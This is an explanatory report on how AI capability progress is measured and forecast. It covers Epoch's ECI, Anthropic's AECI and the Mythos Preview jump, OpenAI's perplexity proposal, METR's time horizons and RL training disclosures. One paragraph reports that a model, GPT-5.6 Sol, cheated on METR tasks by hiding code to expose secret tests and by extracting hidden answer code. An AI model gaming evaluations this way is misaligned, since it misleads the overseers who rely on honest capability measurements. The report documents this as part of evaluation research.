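By September 2026, Epoch AI was fitting the ECI to 59 benchmarks and reporting scores for 264 models. It runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU. Epoch uses each model's best result across settings, so the index estimates what a model can do at its best settings.

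Epoch rescales the scores before fitting them, so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest score a model could properly get, given the errors in the test, counts as 100%. For example, 43% of the questions in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, turned out to be faulty. The most a model could properly score was therefore 57%, and a raw score of 40% counts as 70%.

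The ECI's 59 benchmarks include METR's time horizons, so the two measures are not fully independent evidence when they agree.

Epoch publishes the index on a more readable scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points. The original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.1 scores 137, a difference of more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are less than four percentage points apart on MMLU.

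At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's table with 154, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 153 and GPT-5.2 with 152. The order of the leaders was uncertain because the error ranges for Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 (149 to 157) overlapped.

### Extending the trend

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The growth was close to linear, although the method estimates capability without using dates or compute.

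Extending that line for three years raises the frontier by 1.65 units, to about 4.4 by October 2028. That gain would be like repeating the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 three times. Ho and colleagues also convert the projected score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

This forecast is called naive because it ignores what causes the trend. Slower growth in compute could bend the line down, and AI that speeds up AI research could bend it up. Takeoff forecasters can use the line as a baseline for progress without a stronger feedback loop, but they can't use it to predict when such a loop would start. It is also hard to say what a model with a score of 4.4 could do, since nobody has built one.

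The index can help separate better algorithms from larger training runs, which a chip count can't do. Ho and colleagues write capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

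If the compute of the largest training runs also grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, it adds 0.168 × ln(4.6), or 0.26 units a year. Compute and algorithms would then each supply about half of the total growth. This split is very uncertain, because the Llama generations give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which imply efficiency gains from 20-fold down to 4-fold a year, and the confidence intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. None of these was a reasoning model, so the return to compute may be different now.

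### The faster pace since 2024

Fitting a single straight line to the frontier obscures a change in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines instead, and the best fit had a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 units a year before it to 0.689 after. Epoch AI later reported a 90% acceleration at the same date and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

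The acceleration is probably real, but its size and cause are less certain. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The date of a break depends on only a few frontier models, so the five-month gap may not rule out reasoning models as the cause. The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it because fewer benchmarks cover the older models. GPT-4's error range in the table, 115 to 133, spans more than a year's progress at the later pace.

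Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a future acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. If a real doubling happened in one period out of ten and the method never missed it, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. Outsiders would also have to wait for models to be released, which would add to the two or three months.

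### A forecast for early 2026

Before the ECI existed, Pimpale and colleagues tested how best to forecast benchmark scores from either a model's training compute or its release date. In the direct methods, they fitted an S-curve from that input to the score. In the others, they used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" tested six methods of predicting a model's benchmark score from either its release date or its training compute. For each input, one method predicted the score directly, and two first predicted a general measure of capability and then used that to predict the score. One measure was Elo, a chess-style rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures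 the most variation between models.

To test the methods, the researchers split 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for frontier models across six benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
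|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better input than compute when combined with a general measure, perhaps because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. One weakness of the test was that some forecast periods were only two months long. The actual forecast used release dates and Elo. PC-1 had done slightly better than Elo, but Elo ratings were public for almost every frontier model, while compute figures and full sets of benchmark scores were not.

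A February 2025 paper forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, and that agents with a simple scaffold would score 54%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the forecasts were 66% for the best agents and 55% with a simple scaffold. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, the forecast was 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

The higher SWE-bench forecast was somewhat too optimistic. The best score in Amin's sample was about 81% in March 2026, two months after the forecast date. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because most of their data predated reasoning models. Faulty or unsolvable problems in the test might explain some of the shortfall, since their S-curve could rise to 100%. The six-point error is still smaller than the method's typical error on past data.

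The method was much less informative about AI research. It predicted that agents would match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The researchers had RE-Bench results for only eight models.

### The Mythos jump

In April 2026, outsiders had to interpret a sudden rise that came mostly from one model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview charted scores on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI that also uses internal benchmarks. The chart shows Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at about 153 and Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, at about 161. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

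The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic put the break in the trend. Growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second estimate rests almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and would have been considerably lower if that model had been announced a month later.

One explanation for the jump was that Mythos Preview was a larger model. Leaked material described a new tier of models above Opus, and Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total computing supply that training had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was in line with the old trend, which would make sense if the jump came from size and Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller tier.

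The formula for k gives a rough idea of how much more compute this would take. Anthropic's scale is close to Epoch's for models scored on both, so 8 points is about 0.34 units. If the algorithms had stayed the same, Mythos Preview would have needed about seven times the compute of Opus 4.6. Over the range of k from the Llama models, the estimate runs from 5 to 16 times.

In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Mythos Preview could be an exception, but Greenblatt's guess now looks about ten times too high. Size could still explain the jump. If Opus 4.6 used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for instance, a sevenfold increase would reach only about 10²⁶.

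Faster research was another possible cause. Anthropic credited its human researchers, but outsiders couldn't check this. A one-off increase in size and a lasting increase in research speed could have produced the same score in April, so they could be told apart only by the scores of later models. If research had sped up permanently, later models, including smaller ones, should also have scored above the old trend. Opus 4.7 did not, although it came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview.

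Anthropic might also have tuned the model to its tests, deliberately or not, especially the internal ones. If so, the model's score should have risen more on Anthropic's index than on a public one. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the score to the public scale and got a less impressive jump. But his chart gave the wrong score for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, so his conversion is weak evidence. Most outsiders couldn't run their own tests in April because Anthropic had restricted access to the model.

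In April, outsiders had good evidence of a more capable model but little way to tell what had caused the jump. The causes could also have worked together, since better research can make a larger model worth training.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and needs no test questions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs could agree not to pass certain limits based partly on this measure until they could better understand and monitor their models.

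Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The pre-training loss is the average over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematics problems. With loss measured in natural logarithms, this means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

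Loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. It has no ceiling that models are about to reach, and private code is less likely to leak into training data than a public exam. Labs can also measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before they turn the model into a product. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) agrees that labs can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

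OpenAI's loss curve looks quite different from the ECI trend. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

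Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with AECI scores. The table uses his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and adds Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | OpenAI's loss | Anthropic's AECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

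Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the AECI score rose by 22 points, which is more than a year of frontier progress at the pace since 2024. GPT-4.5 has lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss as one another but score 130, 133 and 140. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, but it does track part of what matters, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o and neither is a reasoning model.

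Kaplan also objects that a lab could change a model's loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's remaining objection is that the proposed limits could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

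Each lab tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slope of the loss between labs but not its level. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Even a comparison within one lab can go wrong if the lab changes how it splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart of loss may not correct for this. If the new set needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have about 5% more loss per token, so a loss of 0.90 would become about 0.95, which could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of code for testing. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

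For takeoff, the harder problem is connecting a level of loss to the automation of research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks there could be a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI itself. But the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn today's pre-trained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. In that case, takeoff could begin with no further fall in loss.

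The two companies' charts also gave outsiders a rare look at unreleased models. OpenAI's included one from November 2026, and Anthropic's included others from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic published the chart on 4 December, so outsiders learned of that model within about five weeks, though they could judge it only by Anthropic's own scores.

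## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI because its unit is human working time. A ten-point gap on the ECI doesn't show what work one model can do that another can't. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

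### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this method gave no usable figure for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and that METR used an expert's figure for those instead.

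Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A stronger model has a higher α. The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The right-hand side is zero at the 50% horizon, so that horizon is 2^(α/β). An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

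In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on the original tasks is roughly 0.6. At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
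| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half. METR doesn't report that figure because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A model with a five-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people five hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

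The fitted curve can also match the results poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every two-to-four-hour task, and those failures pulled the whole curve down, as *How to game the METR plot* points out. The part of the range that mattered most had only 14 samples.

### From seven months to about four

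METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised the task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
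| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It prefers the new set but acknowledges that what it measures has changed a little.

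The same proportional increase in horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

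The best models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, at under four minutes on version 1.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. The growth in those years may therefore exaggerate how much the models improved. But the flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since then. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes on the same tasks, a doubling every 3.7 months.

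### When METR ran out of long tasks

By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that the best models failed to measure those models' time horizons precisely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being below 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, although she didn't take METR's exact figure literally.

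The interval was so wide because few tasks were longer than the horizon of a model this strong, meaning the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A few successes or failures could therefore change the estimate substantially. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set "nearly saturated".

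In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An outsider could infer that Mythos Preview was probably better than earlier models at long tasks, but could hardly tell whether its horizon was two working days or a full working week.

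Errors in task lengths also bias the estimates by flattening the fitted curve. This makes the 80% horizon too short and, for a model that already solves most of the tasks, the 50% horizon too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

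Cheating then made the scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures.

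In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks before its release. The tasks included a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR chose them to help judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and introduced an index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

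If a working week is 40 hours, Astra reached the top of Cotra's range almost four months before the end of the year. The result also fits the faster trend. From Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time predicts 40 hours by Astra's release in September, while a seven-month doubling time predicts 24. The agreement may be partly luck, because the February estimate was very uncertain and METR had changed the tasks.

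The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is direct evidence about their research taste, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would need but an Automated Coder would not.

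The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published nine days after the update, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR's usual method leaves out people who might have finished if they had taken longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

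An error that affects every task equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

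### Extending the line to a one-year task

Suppose Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow fiftyfold to reach a year, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). Reaching a year at 80% success takes another 2.3 doublings if β is 0.6.

| Doubling time | One year at 50% success | One year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | July 2028 | April 2029 |
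| 5.5 months | April 2029 | April 2030 |
| 7 months | December 2029 | April 2031 |

Going from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time delays the 50% date by 17 months and the 80% date by two years. The starting point matters less. If Astra's true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the 50% date would come about five months later at the fastest rate and eight months later at the slowest. These dates are for public models, and a lab would probably have such a model some months earlier.

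### Exponential or faster?

The table assumes a constant doubling time, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the line bends upwards.

The length of task a model can finish might grow faster than exponentially, partly because the skills needed for very long tasks may overlap. A model that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them well enough to finish a six-month project may need little more skill to finish a twelve-month one. Its horizon could also become unlimited at some point, if it could do any task that a person can, whereas a steady exponential always stays finite. The feedback loop behind takeoff would also speed up this growth.

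Even a small, steady change in the doubling time matters in a long extrapolation. If the first doubling after Astra takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 50% horizon reaches a year in about 18 months, in early 2028, instead of the 23 months it would take at a constant doubling time. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, at the start of 2030. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a year in January 2029.

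Outsiders will struggle to tell these curves apart in time. The first two doublings after Astra take eight months with a constant doubling time and 7.6 months with the 10% acceleration. This 12-day difference is far smaller than the gaps between major releases. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly argues that several different curves fit the existing chart.

METR argues that an exponential is the best simple description of the trend because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the data can't show where the curve would level off.

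Continuous acceleration and a single increase in pace around 2024 would both produce the shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024, because each period contains the next. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the November figure should have been below the 89 days that METR found in January for the period since 2024, but it was about 110 days. This weakly favours one increase in pace followed by steady growth, though the two figures come from different tasks and may cover different periods.

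### Which horizon would automate a job?

To use the trend to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, a forecaster needs to know what horizon such an AI would have, and nobody has measured this. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the predicted date just over six months earlier.

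METR warns against assuming that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could do a normal day's work. The people it timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who already knows the project might finish the same work much faster. If the employee needs two hours for a task that takes a newcomer eight, an AI with an eight-hour horizon can match only two hours of the employee's work on it.

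The steps of a long task, in METR's sense, build on one another, as in debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once. Much of a programmer's job may consist of shorter pieces, so AI could automate a large part of it before reaching a horizon of months. But it might not be able to take over the whole job if the rest depends on colleagues or on years of knowledge about the software.

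The meaning of 80% success is also disputed. It could be the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length or on one picked at random. The second definition gives a shorter horizon, because some randomly picked tasks are much harder than average and lower the overall success rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons roughly fit the first definition and are about ten times longer than they would be under the second. METR, in its note on modelling assumptions, suggests that the horizons should instead be raised by perhaps 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold cut would delay any 80% milestone by 13 months, while a 20% increase would bring it forward by one month.

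In some domains the measure doesn't work. When METR compared domains, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β, the slope relating success to task length, was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that slope, doubling a task's length barely affects success, and the 80% horizon is nearly 50 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Where the measure did work, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

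### Clean tests and messy work

METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Labs can also use automatic scoring to train models by reinforcement learning, so models have improved fastest at work that is easiest to test. It is much harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because the value of that choice may not be clear for months.

The problem probably grows with task length. An automatic test for a ten-minute function is easy to write, but a month-long project usually involves unclear requirements and decisions that only a person can judge. *Benchmarking real work* argues that METR's main task collection contains too few tasks of this kind and may therefore overstate how well AI handles long work. It proposes that engineers save a copy of their code and a rough specification before starting a real task. Because they would have just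 done the work themselves, they could check an AI's attempt with much less effort than an outsider could.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that AI agents working on real issues from large open-source software projects performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use, for example because other programmers can't maintain it. METR checked every issue by hand and judged that none needed private knowledge, so missing context probably didn't cause the failures.

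The gap remained in November 2026. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

The forecast depends on whether the gap between clean and messy work is constant. If messiness always makes the horizon ten times shorter and horizons double every four months, AI will reach each milestone on messy work about 13 months later than on clean work. METR found similar growth rates in different domains, which supports a constant gap, although most of those domains also had automatic scoring. If horizons on messy work double more slowly, the delay will keep growing, and no fixed correction to METR's trend will give the right date. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's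 and Google's internal data that the gap is widening.

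## What release papers reveal about reinforcement learning and training environments

Until 2024, labs built stronger models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. Reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a computer can grade then gave them a second thing to scale. A forecast that extends recent trends depends on how much further labs can scale RL, and on whether RL also improves models at tasks they weren't trained on.

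### How a model learns from graded tasks

An RL environment has a task, tools for doing it and an automatic grader. The model attempts the same task several times, and the grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

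If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model passes with probability p, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is almost 100% when p is 50%, but only 15% when p is 1% or 99%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. As a model improves, it therefore stops learning from the tasks it has mastered, and the lab needs harder ones.

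### What closed labs have shown

Most of what outsiders know about RL at closed labs comes from launch charts. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing that scores on AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose steadily with RL compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, but the axis was logarithmic and covered a hundredfold increase. A chart in the o3 launch video extended the curve by another factor of ten. xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

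Disclosures in 2026 were similarly incomplete. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy also rising on tasks not seen in training. But a step can include any number of attempts of any length, so outsiders can't convert steps into operations. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the RL for MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain a similar steady climb "over many thousands of steps".

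### What open-weight developers publish

Open-weight developers sometimes give the missing numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has disclosed enough to show how RL's share of compute grew.

| Model | Date | Compute relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% (all post-training) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% (RL) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% (RL) |

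The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training and 2.66 million of pre-training. RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as it extended RL, and expects further gains from a larger budget. DeepSeek may still have been devoting a much smaller share of its training compute to RL than xAI had five months earlier.

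DeepSeek also lists the tasks on which V3.2 practised using tools.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | generated by AI |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real | taken from the internet |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | real | taken from the internet |
| General tasks | 4,417 | generated by AI | generated by AI |

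The software tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek collected bug reports and the fixes programmers wrote for them. An AI agent then built a working copy of each project. DeepSeek kept the copy only if the programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no other tests.

For the general tasks, an AI agent built 1,827 environments. For each one, it filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and invented a simple task with a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder step by step. One task was to plan a three-day trip with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is easy to check but takes a long search to find. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of the model solved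 12% and the best closed model tested solved 62%.

Counts of environments and tasks are a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning a model received. DeepSeek's 1,827 general environments supplied only about a twentieth of its roughly 85,000 tasks, and a bug that takes ten minutes to fix counts as one task, just like a bug that takes a day.

It is also hard to tell how much of a model's improvement came from RL. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with RL first on reasoning, then on work as an agent, then on general use. *GLM-5* (2026) reports an average improvement of about 20% over GLM-4.7 on eight benchmarks. But GLM-5 also had 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and Z.ai had increased the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe, a test of tool use, while two rival Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2, scored 35.6% and 29.4%. But those models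 differ from V3.2 in much more than their training environments.

### How good a guide open models are

If open-weight models were far behind closed ones, we could learn little about frontier training from their methods. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

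Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months on the ECI since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate a gap of 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. This suggests public benchmarks overstate how close open models are to closed ones, perhaps because open-model developers train on similar questions. All these comparisons use released models, so the gap between open models and the labs' best internal models is larger.

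A developer can also reach the same score through distillation, which means training its model to imitate a stronger one, and so gain some of the benefits of RL without doing all of it. Closed labs have more compute and many more users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they may be training directly on user feedback, which a developer without a large product can't copy. DeepSeek attributes the gap between open and closed models partly to open developers using too little compute for post-training. Its figures are therefore more useful as a rough minimum for RL's share at closed labs than as an estimate of it.

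### Projecting RL with an S-curve

Pre-training has well-established formulas for predicting a large run from small ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent for RL, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

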